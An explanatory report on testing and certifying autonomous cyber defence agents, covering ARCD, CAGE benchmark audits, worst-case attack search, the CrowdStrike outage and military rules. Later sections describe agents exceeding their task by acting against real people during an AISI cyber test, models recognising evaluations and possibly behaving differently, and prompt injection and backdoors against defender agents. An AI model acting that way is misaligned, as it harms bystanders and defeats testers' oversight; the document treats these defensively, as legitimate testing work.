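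ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that system owners would keep control of their agents and authorise them to make significant changes in real time. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* adds that government bodies or regulators might also set limits. These powers could conflict. If a national countermeasure blocks a website that a hospital needs to order blood, someone must already have decided whether the hospital can make an exception. Sharing blocks between organisations creates a similar risk, because an intruder who fools one organisation's agent could get a harmless site blocked everywhere. Requiring evidence from two unconnected organisations would make that harder.

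Practitioners welcomed the aim but doubted it could be achieved, and Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote of "significant delivery challenges". Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and slow patching would keep most important organisations from defending themselves at machine speed. He also expects cost to be a problem for public bodies. Michael Jepson of the security company CybaVerse argued that attackers usually get in through weak passwords, poorly enforced login checks and bad configuration, which Cyber Shield is not designed to counter. That objection is only partly right, since an agent could also look for weak passwords, but getting 5,000 employees to change how they log in takes managers and training as well as software.

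Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a cyber-training company, asked whether anyone would act on a large-scale scanner's findings. The question matters most at the start because, according to ITPro, the agents will identify flaws first and repair them automatically later. Until then, people will have to make the repairs, and Anthropic's backlog grew by almost 3,000 flaws in under six months.

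## Testing the system against realistic attacks

Before an agent patches servers or isolates machines by itself, testers should attack a network it is defending and record what the agent does. Almost all published results concern cyber defence agents. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, say they know of no defender in production use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. The evidence for such defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks, so a buyer must judge them by their tests.

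### From simulation to limited live use

The tests should start with cheap attacks that testers can repeat thousands of times and end with real work on a few real machines.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A program represents machines, attacks and responses as changes in its own data | How often the agent fails over thousands of attacks | Whether its commands work on real equipment |
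| Emulation | Virtual machines run real operating systems and device software | Whether the commands work, and some of what they break | How the agent copes with a whole organisation at work |
| Copy of the live network, or a cyber range (a practice network for exercises) | Attackers and simulated users are active for hours | How much the attack and the defence each disrupt normal work | What real staff and forgotten equipment do |
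| Running alongside people | The agent reads live data and records what it would do, but has no power to act | Its false-positive rate on real activity | The consequences of its actions |
| Limited live use | The agent takes reversible actions on a few machines | Whether permissions, reports and the undo function work | Rare failures, because it makes few decisions |

Suppose the example hospital runs its agent alongside the analysts for 90 days. The agent would have isolated 60 machines, and investigation shows that 12 were healthy. The hospital has learned this without interrupting anyone's work. But if no serious attack happened in those 90 days, it has learned almost nothing about which attacks the agent would miss, so testers should stage realistic ones.

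Analysts should record their own decisions before seeing the agent's, to limit automation bias. Even then, once an analyst has isolated a machine, nobody can observe what would have happened under the agent's plan.

Limited live use on 20 office laptops might produce two isolations a month, far too few to estimate an error rate. It is still worth doing because it tests what earlier stages leave out, such as whether users know whom to call when their laptop loses its connection. When a late stage reveals a fault, the developer should reproduce it in the simulator, where running it 1,000 more times takes little effort.

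### Britain's ARCD programme

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD), a public example of staged testing. The programme ran for four years, until March 2025, and developed ways for military platforms and networks to defend themselves. According to QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, the consultancy Frazer-Nash led the track that built the agents, and the defence technology company QinetiQ led the track that evaluated them. This separation is valuable because developers tend to test their own agent on the situations they had in mind when they trained it.

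The test process has six phases. QinetiQ's public summary doesn't name them, but it gives three principles behind them. The process is iterative, with cycles of evaluation and refinement. It is evidence-based, so each test should reduce some uncertainty about the agent. It also focuses on risk, so evaluators identify the main risks, estimate and report them, and update the estimates as results arrive. The hospital's list might include the risk that the agent isolates the laboratory server during a routine update. If testers stage 100 updates and the agent never does this, they can lower their estimate of the risk to under about 3%.

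Frazer-Nash, ADSP and BMT trained the agents for the programme's demonstration, and QinetiQ evaluated them independently. Training and the first evaluation took place in PrimAITE, a simulator that QinetiQ (2024) also released to outside users. The best agent then moved to PalisAIDE, which Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* describes as a full virtual cyber range. A software harness called ARCHON connected the agent to both environments with little extra work.

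Both environments represented a realistic military communication network, with two types of attacker and a range of ordinary users. QinetiQ gave those users four mission objectives, some military and some about the network, and scored the defender by how well it enabled the users to meet them. Scoring it by the number of clean machines would have rewarded a defender that disconnects everyone, though that number would have been easier to collect. Commanders can also interpret "the orders arrived on time" more easily than a reward of −191.

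QinetiQ first measured the network with no attack and no defender, then the damage from attacks, and then how well the defender restored the network. It also measured any harm the defender did when nobody was attacking. These invented results show why that measurement matters:

| Share of missions that succeed | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defender | 96% | 55% |
| With the defender | 93% | 80% |

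The defender saves 25 missions in 100 under attack and loses 3 in 100 otherwise. If q is the share of missions that come under attack, it helps on average only when:

25 × q > 3 × (1 − q)

The defender raises the overall success rate only when more than about 11% of missions come under attack. If one mission in 20 is attacked, the defender lowers the rate from about 94% to 92%. A commander might still want it if the missions it saves matter more than the ones it causes to fail, but a test that consisted only of attacks would not have revealed this drop.

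A test also needs an attacker that can break into undefended networks, because any defender looks effective against a weak attacker. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a design that first checks whether the attacking agent has this ability, then compares its success on the same infrastructure with and without defenders.

QinetiQ's summary gives no scores, so outsiders can copy the method but can't tell how good the agents were. It does report that performance changed between PrimAITE and PalisAIDE, which the evaluators found were configured differently, and that more varied training could make agents more robust. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides such gaps into two kinds. The virtual network may differ from the real one, for example because a simulated machine restarts instantly. The developers may also have modelled the task badly, for example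 by giving the agent information that no real sensor supplies. An agent can also learn to exploit quirks of the simulator and then behave unpredictably on a real network.

The evaluators passed their findings back to the developers. This feedback improves the agent, but with each round the developers also learn more about the evaluators' scenarios, so a buyer should keep some networks and attackers secret until the final test.

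Other ARCD projects moved on to physical equipment. BMT and ADSP put a team of learned agents on Dstl's stand-in for a warship's control system, and Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) calls this a world first for a representative military control system. Dstl wrote a layer of software between the agents and the equipment to narrow the gap between simulation and the real equipment. That layer becomes part of the defence, so anyone who deploys the agents has to test it too.

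### What the CAGE scores measured

ARCD's researchers and many others also used the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests in a simulator called CybORG. In the first two, entrants built an agent to defend a small company network. In the third, they built a team of agents to defend a network of drones, and in the fourth, a team to defend a larger company network.

The early scores looked excellent. In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a winning defender lost an average of 8.09 points over 100 steps against the harder of two attackers, less than the 10-point penalty for a single step with the main server compromised. It lost no points against an attacker that did nothing, so it passed a simple version of ARCD's test of whether a defender does harm when there is no attack.

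However, those attackers were fixed programs that competitors could train against. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the winner of the first challenge trained one policy against each of two attackers and a third policy to choose between them. This approach works well in the contest but prepares a defender poorly for a third kind of attacker. Under ARCD, BAE Systems later trained new attackers against the winner of the second challenge and found it "highly exploitable". The simulator also had faults. *CybORG++* (2024) lists defensive actions that didn't work as intended, including a decoy for one program that the simulator treated as a decoy for another.

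Rice and colleagues audited the fourth challenge, CAGE 4, in November 2026. They reran its two standard defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, and got scores close to the published ones: −191 for KEEP and −131 for H-MARL, where zero is best. But they also found that the scores measure less than they seem to:

- The evaluation fixes the random events in the network but not the random choices in the defender's own policy. Two runs of an identical policy differed by up to 14.9 points, while first and second place on the leaderboard were 4.65 points apart.
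- The simulator charges one point each time a defender orders it to restore a machine, a charge missing from the published reward tables. It accounts for about 40 of the 51 points that separated KEEP from H-MARL in a direct comparison.
- The simulator silently ignores an order to an agent that is still busy with its last one, but charges for a restoration anyway. When the auditors switched off the check that stops KEEP from sending such orders, its score fell by almost 100 points.

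A buyer can apply the audit's method to any vendor's benchmark by running the same agent ten times and checking whether its scores vary by more than the vendor's advertised lead. Retraining adds more variation. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its training program, the resulting defenders scored from −190 to −317. A test result therefore applies only to the trained version tested, even if the vendor trains the next one in the same way.

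### Moving to an unfamiliar network

A hospital's network won't match the one a vendor trained its agent on. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which policies trained in simulation succeeded as little as 66% of the time when moved to emulation. It skips the simulator and trains directly on an emulated network.

Results from attack agents are similar. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved attackers between simulators after translating the inputs and actions of one into those of the other. One attacker won 99.1% of its games in its original simulator and 47.4% in the new one. With a second method, the figures were 60.5% and 45.2%, but the gap narrowed only because the attacker did worse in the original simulator. Buyers should therefore judge a system by its score on the new network, not by the size of the drop.

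Some designs cope better with change. A social-learning method from the Smith Institute, funded by ARCD, trained agents on a simulated network of nine machines. In early results, those agents had an 88.4% win rate on a simulated network of 50 machines. This suggests that they can handle a larger network, but it doesn't test whether they can handle a more realistic one.

The cyber range study by Nyberg and colleagues is the most informative about realism. They trained defenders in a simulator and then ran them on 37 virtual machines. The score adds the cost of machines the attacker reached to the cost of machines the defender shut down or cut off. These are the average costs with simulated office workers active:

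| Defender | Attacker that heads for one target | Attacker that explores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written policy | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned policy | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned policy, trained with some false alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Doing nothing worked better against the targeted attacker than any automated defender, and as well as the human defenders. This attacker reached few valuable machines, and the defenders spent most of their effort on false alerts from ordinary work. A calculation from the separate attack and defence costs shows that the best automated defender would be worth using only if damage from this attacker counted about 3.4 times as much. The learned policies beat the hand-written one only when their training had included false alerts.

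That training used a false-alert rate of 1%. On the range, the measured rate was 1.7% without users and 3.3% with them, so the simulator produced too few false alerts. A developer could first measure the rate on the customer's own network and train with that. The human result should be treated with more caution because only five people took part, three against one attacker and two against the other.

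Language-model defenders can be unreliable on a particular network, even though they need no training on it. *COHORT* tested agents that write changes for real firewall, switch and router software, then replayed the original attack to see whether each change had worked. Over 1,782 attempts on three emulated networks, 46.7% of the changes hindered the attack and left the network connected. A single agent with the same model and tools succeeded 10.7% of the time, so most of the success came from dividing the work among specialised agents that checked one another.

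The pass mark was low. A change passed if it reduced the attacker's progress at all and one machine could still reach another and load a web page, so a change that blocked laboratory results could have passed. A hospital that copies the method should add its own checks, such as sending a test result from the laboratory to a ward.

In the 18 trials of *PocketAgents*, language-model defenders contained the attack 13 times (72%). In four other trials the model's report failed a format check, and in one the model decided to take no action. With so few trials, the true containment rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 90%.

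### How many clean trials are enough

If an agent fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to:

p = 3/n

Thirty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would then take about 4,700 trials. Testers should fix the number of trials in advance, because these calculations don't apply if they keep testing until the record looks good.

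Nyberg and colleagues ran each defender about 30 times. Each run took two hours, plus half an hour for the network to settle, so 3,000 runs would occupy one range for more than ten months. Most testers will have to do large numbers of runs in simulation and use the range to check whether the simulator is accurate.

The owner also has to decide what counts as a trial, because an agent that assesses 1,000 alerts a day and fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 could still make nearly one mistake a day.

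The trials also have to be independent. If a tester runs 300 attacks on each of ten networks, but the agent's failures depend on a network's layout, the tester has only ten independent cases. If the agent doesn't fail on any of the ten, the tester can conclude only that it fails on fewer than about 26% of similar networks.

Above all, the formula assumes that future cases resemble the test cases. That assumption is reasonable for harmless activity, but an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose an agent fails against one in every 10,000 variants of an attack. It has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 random trials, but an attacker who finds a variant that works can use it every time.

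### Searching for the worst case

Testers can look for the variants of an attack that hurt the defender most before an attacker finds them. They change the attack, keep the most damaging changes, and repeat. BAE Systems did this for ARCD by training an attacker against a fixed defender and measuring how much better it did than the standard attacker. When BAE then trained defenders against many such attackers, the defenders became harder to exploit.

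*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to search for attack strategies. One model summarises the logs of earlier attacks, a second proposes a new strategy, and a third turns it into a program that attacks the defender. Training then rewards the second model for strategies that do more damage. Across four CAGE 4 defenders, the resulting attacks worsened scores by an average of 628%. The search also found tactics that the standard attacker never used, such as avoiding decoys.

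Rice and colleagues got a similar effect without a search. They rewrote the standard attacker by hand so that it took control of machines faster, kept returning to those it already controlled and spent more of its time doing damage. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points and H-MARL's from 136 to 843, both about six times as much. An assessor with a few days and no language model can therefore learn a lot by changing the attacker's priorities.

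The attackers in *Trident* could attack the same defender repeatedly and see the results, an advantage that real attackers may lack. Repeated attacks on a single hospital would probably set off an investigation early on. But an attacker who buys the same product can practise on a private copy, so a vendor should assume that attackers will have practised against its product.

An owner needs random trials to estimate how often the agent disrupts ordinary work, and worst-case searches to find out how badly a determined attacker could beat it. A search can prove that a failure exists, but finding none doesn't give a failure rate, because a better search might have succeeded. The report should therefore state how long the search ran, what it could change and what information it had about the defender. For the simple gate in front of the agent, model checking can cover every state in the model.

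After fixing a failure, developers should keep the attack that caused it as a permanent test, then search for new attacks, since the fix may have made another one possible. People should also attack the system. ARCD planned a five-day exercise in which professional testers would attack one of its agents for the first time.

### Attacking the defender itself

In all these tests, the attacker tries to get past the defender to reach something on the network. An attacker may also try to manipulate the defender's decisions. To test for falsified sensor data, the tester forges or suppresses alerts so that the agent isolates a healthy machine or ignores an infected one. To test for planted instructions, the tester puts orders in text that a language-model agent will read, such as an email subject or a file name. The 628% from *Trident* reflects neither kind of attack, because the attackers in that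 test changed their tactics but did not tamper with the defender's data.

A useful test counts what the agent proposes separately from what takes effect. Here are invented results for the hospital's agent, whose gate requires evidence from both the machine and the network equipment before any isolation:

| Condition | Agent proposed isolating a healthy server | Isolation took effect |
|---|---|---|
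| No tampering | 3 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Instruction planted in a log | 24 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Forged alerts from the server | 60 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Forged alerts from the server and the network equipment | 150 of 300 | 150 of 300 |

The planted instruction makes the agent eight times as likely to propose the wrong action, but the gate blocks that action every time. The gate fails completely when the tester forges both kinds of evidence, so the hospital should protect the network equipment's alerts before it spends more on the model. The first row is needed to tell how many of the wrong proposals came from the tampering.

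Testers should also try to make the agent do nothing. The format check in *PocketAgents* blocks malformed commands, but an attacker who could make the model's reports fail the check every time would disable the defence. A fallback rule or an immediate call to an analyst would limit the harm, and the test should confirm that the system uses one of them.

A low attack success rate can be misleading if the attacker can keep trying. If each planted message has a 1% chance of working and nobody notices the failures, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 messages will work. The report should therefore state how many attempts the attacker could make before an alarm goes off.

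An attacker might tamper with the model before the hospital buys it, for example by adding a backdoor during training. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular signal. Random trials will almost certainly not contain the signal, and a search may not find it either. The Alan Turing Institute's research centre for ARCD worked on ways to reduce this risk. A buyer can also ask who had access to the training data and the finished model.

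### When the model recognises the test

A language-model agent may behave differently if it works out that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a pre-release test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. AISI was not testing network defence, and a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, but testers can't assume that it would behave the same way in real use.

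Trials without a failure are weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. If a model suspects a test in 96% of 3,000 trials, only 120 trials show no suspicion. A perfect record in those 120 would show a failure rate below 2.5%, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 unsuspecting trials would support. Even 2.5% is optimistic, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

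Testers can measure how much an agent's behavior changes when it suspects a test by running the same attack with and without obvious signs of one, such as machines named "target1" and "target2". If the agent isolates healthy machines in 2% of runs with the signs and 6% without them, the 2% figure is no use to a buyer. Matching rates are some reassurance, though the agent may have recognized both versions as tests.

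Running the agent alongside people helps more, because the data is real and there are fewer signs that it is being tested. It may still detect that its commands have no effect. Once it is in live use, the owner can mix a few staged attacks into its normal work, as with the planted requests that test analysts.

Test networks must also keep capable agents contained. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people, which was outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A company that runs a language-model attacker on a copy of its network should take the same three precautions, since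 a hastily made copy may still contain working passwords for the original.

### Combining live and simulated trials for physical systems

Physical defences need the same sequence, and DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends continuous and adversarial testing for autonomous military systems. But each live trial uses up fuel, targets and range time, so a ship's crew can't run 3,000 missile attacks. Some trials are too dangerous to run at all, such as flying a full airliner past a gun to see whether it fires.

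Testers can mix real and simulated elements in the same trial. A real radar might track two real drones while a computer adds 38 simulated ones to the radar picture, so that the system faces a saturation attack but only two drones have to fly. The computer can also add a simulated airliner with a failed transponder.

Britain's *Project Zeus* demonstrated a test bed of this kind over three days in October 2023, at Radnor Range in Wales. Ten small and medium-sized companies worked with the Ministry of Defence to build a layered digital version of the range and connect the ministry's simulation software to existing models of the systems under test. The project aimed to test uncrewed systems under difficulties such as satellite navigation problems, bad weather and awkward terrain, and then to check the simulation results in live trials.

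The ministry called the demonstration of this testing method a success, but its account gives no figures for how closely the simulated and live results agreed. The project was also about uncrewed systems in general, not weapons that intercept missiles. The demonstration is evidence that engineers can connect the parts of such a test, but not that the results are accurate enough to justify approving a defensive system.

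An assessor can check the simulator's accuracy by running the same cases in simulation and in live trials. Suppose the simulator predicts that a radar will detect a small drone at 6 kilometres, but in 30 live flights the average detection range is 4 kilometres. Against a drone flying at 50 metres a second, the system then has 40 seconds less to respond than it had in the simulated engagements. The engineers should correct the radar model, repeat the simulated trials, and fly new live cases to check the correction.

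Three thousand simulated engagements without a failure suggest a failure rate below 0.1%, but only if the simulator includes whatever causes real failures. Thirty live engagements without a failure show directly that the rate is below about 10%. Any claim of a rate between those two figures depends on how well the assessor has checked the simulator, particularly in the conditions where the system is most likely to fail.

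## What a certificate covers, and how the evidence is kept current

Vendors keep changing defensive software to keep up with attackers, and each change can make earlier test results out of date. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The computers were running Falcon, a CrowdStrike product that detects and blocks attacks. Falcon's main program had gone through a Microsoft certification programme, and the update had passed CrowdStrike's own checks.

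### How a checked update crashed the machines

Falcon runs a sensor on each computer. The sensor operates partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can stop a malicious program before it does damage, but an error there can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor's code and, between releases, sends out content files that define the suspicious behaviour the sensor looks for.

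CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mistake in a release from five months earlier:

1. In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor gained a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition of this feature listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The tests and the first few content files used a wildcard for the 21st input, meaning that any value would do. The sensor therefore never tried to read it.
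3. On 19 July, a new content file gave a specific pattern for the 21st input. CrowdStrike's validator passed the file because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs.
4. The sensor tried to read the missing input, went past the end of its list into other memory, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike puts each new Windows release of the sensor through Windows Hardware Quality Labs, Microsoft's testing programme for drivers, which run in the kernel. The sensor uses the latest content files during those tests, but the July file did not exist when version 7.11 was tested. CrowdStrike classes content files as "configuration data", not code, so it could send out new ones without a new certificate.

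The certificate covered the faulty code but not the update that triggered the fault. Version 7.11 did not check that an input existed before reading it, and the certification tests missed this. Five months of trouble-free use didn't reveal the bug either, because no content file had yet used the 21st input. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says, citing an outside review, that attackers could not have exploited the bug.

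The company listed six gaps and a remedy for each:

| Gap | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Nothing compared the number of inputs in the definition with the number in the code | The software that builds the sensor now compares them |
| The sensor didn't check that an input existed before reading it | It now checks, and the code supplies all 21 inputs |
| All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard for the 21st input | The tests try a specific pattern for every input |
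| The validator assumed that the sensor supplied 21 inputs | It rejects patterns for inputs that the sensor doesn't supply |
| After testing the first content of each type, CrowdStrike relied on the validator for the rest | It tests all new content before release |
| New content did not go out in stages | It goes to successively larger groups of machines, with a pause after each, and customers can choose when and where to install it |

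CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code. By 29 July, about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again.

Releasing the update in stages would probably have prevented most of the damage. The sensor crashed the next time Windows sent it a notification of the relevant kind, so the fault would have shown up quickly even in a small first group of machines. If that group had been 0.1% of the machines that crashed, the update would have crashed about 8,500 computers instead of 8.5 million.

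The faulty file contained fixed rules, which CrowdStrike describes as separate from Falcon's AI models. Engineers could therefore find the exact mistake and write a test for it. If a new version of a learned model starts isolating the wrong machines, engineers may have no single line to correct.

### Whether to certify AI or control it

In *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019) argue that standards for defensive AI should not aim to make people trust it. They use "trust" to mean handing over a task with little or no control over how it is done, and "reliance" to mean keeping some control, including the power to stop the system.

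They argue that trust makes sense only if someone can estimate how likely the system is to behave as expected, and that nobody can do this for defensive AI. Attackers can corrupt the data that a model learns from. In one study they cite, adding 8% of false data to a system that sets drug doses changed the doses by 75% for half the patients. Attackers can also plant a backdoor, so a good record doesn't show that the system is sound. Testing every possible altered input isn't practical.

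Taddeo and colleagues still want organisations to use defensive AI, and they propose three requirements:

- Reliable suppliers should develop their models in-house, and collect and store the training data themselves, because commercial cloud services give attackers a way in.
- Standards should require developers to train the system against an AI attacker, and should specify how sophisticated that attacker must be.
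- The supplier should keep a clone of the system in controlled conditions, attack it regularly, and compare the deployed system with it around the clock. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, the supplier raises an alert.

They accept that these requirements may cost too much for ordinary commercial products, but say that national security and defence should meet them in full. The first requirement has become harder to meet since 2019, because few security companies could build a leading language model themselves.

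The clone is a good way to find out whether someone has altered the deployed copy. It is less useful against a backdoor that was there before the supplier made the clone, because both copies contain it. If both receive the same live data, they will respond to the attacker's signal in the same way.

Taddeo and colleagues suggest that the threshold could be zero for systems that meet their first two requirements. A zero threshold would set off constant alarms with a language model, because its answers vary. If two identical copies disagree on 2% of decisions and make 1,000 decisions a day, the supplier should expect about 20 disagreements a day. An alarm set at 34 disagreements a day would go off by chance about once a year.

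Part of their objection depends on their definition of trust, which rules out supervision. A certificate can record how a system performed in certain tests without requiring supervision to end. But they are right that a certificate is weak evidence about a system that attackers are trying to corrupt, so the authority should make monitoring a condition of the certificate.

The computer scientist Michael Fisher (not the Fisher who described HACMS) and his colleagues are more hopeful about certification. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates an autonomous system into three layers: reactions, rules and principles. For the hospital's agent, a reaction might be dropping a connection, and the rules would be its permissions table. Principles, such as putting patients' safety first, would apply where the rules conflict or don't cover the situation.

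The layers need different evidence. Engineers can test reactions thousands of times and prove that a gate enforces the rules, but nobody has formally defined what putting patients first means. An authority could therefore certify the lower two layers and require the agent to call a person whenever a decision depends on the third layer.

Certificates also have practical advantages over monitoring alone. One laboratory can spend ten months running thousands of attacks on a practice network on behalf of 200 hospitals, which couldn't each do this themselves. Every buyer then gets the same minimum level of testing, and each hospital tests only what is particular to its own network.

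A good certificate also makes it clear who is responsible for what. Suppose Falcon's certificate had been limited to version 7.11 with the content files of a given date. Buyers would have known that it didn't cover later files, and could have asked CrowdStrike who was checking them. After an accident, the same wording would show whether the vendor had shipped something uncovered or the customer had used the product in an unapproved way.

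### A small assurance case

An assurance case gives the reasoning that a certificate omits. It starts with a claim, breaks it into checkable statements, and attaches evidence to each. It should also record doubts about each piece of evidence and the events that would invalidate it.

Suppose the hospital wants to let its agent isolate office workstations and report afterwards. The claim might be: "Version 4.2 of the agent can isolate office workstations at this hospital without asking first, because this will save staff more time than it wastes and will not cut off a protected machine." The evidence is invented:

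| Statement | Evidence | Known doubt | What makes the evidence void |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't cut off a protected machine | A model check of the gate, and 300 attempts on a test copy, all blocked | The network plan may be out of date | Any change to the gate or the wiring |
| Its mistakes waste little time | In 90 days alongside analysts, it would have isolated 12 healthy workstations, at two hours each | Nobody installed major new software in those 90 days | A new model, or new software on the workstations |
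| It stops most attacks that start on a workstation | It contained 44 of 50 attacks by outside testers within five minutes | The true rate could be as low as 76% | A new model, or an attack technique that the testers didn't use |
| Staff can quickly undo an isolation | 60 unannounced trials, all reversed within a minute | Most of the trials took place by day | A new login system, or fewer staff at night |

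The argument connects these statements to the claim. The 12 mistakes would waste 24 hours of work every 90 days. In the earlier example, waiting for an analyst during a real attack led to the loss of 50 hours, so the agent saves time overall if it prevents at least one such loss every six months.

The table is missing a figure this calculation needs, which is how often attacks reach the hospital's workstations. The hospital could add its incident records for the past three years. A reviewer should look for other gaps. For example, a computer on the office list might control a drug cabinet on a ward, and isolating the computer would lock the cabinet. The case therefore needs a fifth statement, that no computer on the list controls equipment, and someone has to walk round the wards to check this.

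The doubts also show where more testing would help. If the system were tested on about 100 attacks and contained the same share, the lowest likely containment rate would rise from 76% to 80%, the minimum the hospital requires.

The vendor will probably write most of the case because it knows the product best. Since the vendor also wants the claim to succeed, an outside assessor should write the column of doubts.

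Writing the case down might have helped CrowdStrike. The claim would have been that a new content file can't crash the sensor, and the evidence would have been that the validator had passed the file. That evidence held only if the sensor supplied all 21 inputs. An assessor who saw this assumption could have tested it with a single file. The first file to use the 21st input would also have been an obvious reason to test again.

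### What governments ask for

Governments ask for some of this evidence, mostly for military systems, but a cyber defence agent can fall between their rules.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing of every weapon it covers and calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before forces receive them.

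The exemption for supervised defence of crewed ships and staffed bases removes only these senior approvals, so a gun like Phalanx still has to go through the tests. The directive also exempts supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations, and autonomous systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Officials have to record that an exemption applies, both before development and before fielding.

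Some of the directive's requirements are hard to test. It requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't define the phrase. Just Security notes that in 2016 American diplomats called this vagueness deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. Even if so, an assessor can't fail a system against a requirement with no stated limit. The owner would have to set a limit for each use, such as a minimum time for the operator to stop an engagement.

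According to Arms Control Today, a draft law that a US Senate committee finished in June 2026 would require ways for people to intervene or stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also write the directive's review process into law and create a store of reports on failures and near misses. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to judge whether systems work against realistic opponents, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

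The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the public rule.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' judgment. DefenseScoop (2023) found the Pentagon unwilling to say much about its reviews of autonomous weapons, so outsiders may find it hard to tell how strictly it applies either version. Procedures for counter-drone weapons are also changing. Vincent reports that November's corrected memo no longer includes a line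 about which lawyer would help coordinate the reviews before fielding.

The White House memorandum also tells national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. They may classify some of these methods, so vendors and outside researchers may not see them all.

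The Pentagon's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (Department of War, 2026), an instruction that took effect on 15 July, sets rules for some of the cyber capabilities that directive 3000.09 leaves out. It covers tools for attacking other networks or gathering intelligence from them, including tools that use AI. It appears not to cover an agent that only defends its own network, and it excludes unmodified products that the public can obtain.

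The instruction is still a useful model for a defence agent. Its test topics include "co-optability", which means how easily someone could take over the tool or reuse it without permission, and the harm the tool might do to systems that aren't its target. Evaluators must be able to work independently, document the conditions in which the tool would fail, and keep evaluating it with data from real operations.

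Commanders can waive some, but not all, of the tests in an emergency. The officials in charge of the tool must complete the skipped tests later and report what happened under the waiver. But the template for requesting a waiver allows one with no end date, so the skipped tests can be left without a deadline.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a broader policy, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers AI across British defence, so it applies to cyber agents too. It makes named senior people responsible for AI and requires teams to assess each system's risks throughout its life. It mostly sets duties like these rather than pass marks, so each project still has to decide what result is good enough.

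The European Defence Agency, which helps EU countries cooperate on defence, published a white paper with non-binding advice on trustworthy military AI in May 2025. NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard in 2023 and hoped to finish it that year. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO still described alliance-wide testing of AI as a goal.

A shared standard would be useful because allies phrase their requirements differently. The Cove, an Australian Army site, identifies three wordings among Australia's coalition partners. A vendor may therefore have to prepare different evidence about the same system for each country.

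The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A product sold to both armies and hospitals comes under the Act for its civilian use. Even then, the Act's strictest rules probably won't apply to a cyber defence agent. Those rules cover safety components of critical infrastructure, for instance, but according to the Act's introductory text, components used only for cybersecurity don't count.

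For three kinds of system, the position is roughly this:

| Rule or guidance | A hospital's cyber defence agent | An army's cyber defence agent | A ship's anti-missile gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive 3000.09 | No | No | Yes, usually without senior approval |
| US instruction on cyberspace effects | No | Only if it can also attack or spy on other networks | No |
| Britain's JSP 936 | No | Yes, in British forces | Yes, in British forces, if it uses AI |
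| European Defence Agency white paper | No | Advice only | Advice only |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the EU, but probably not the strictest rules | No | No |

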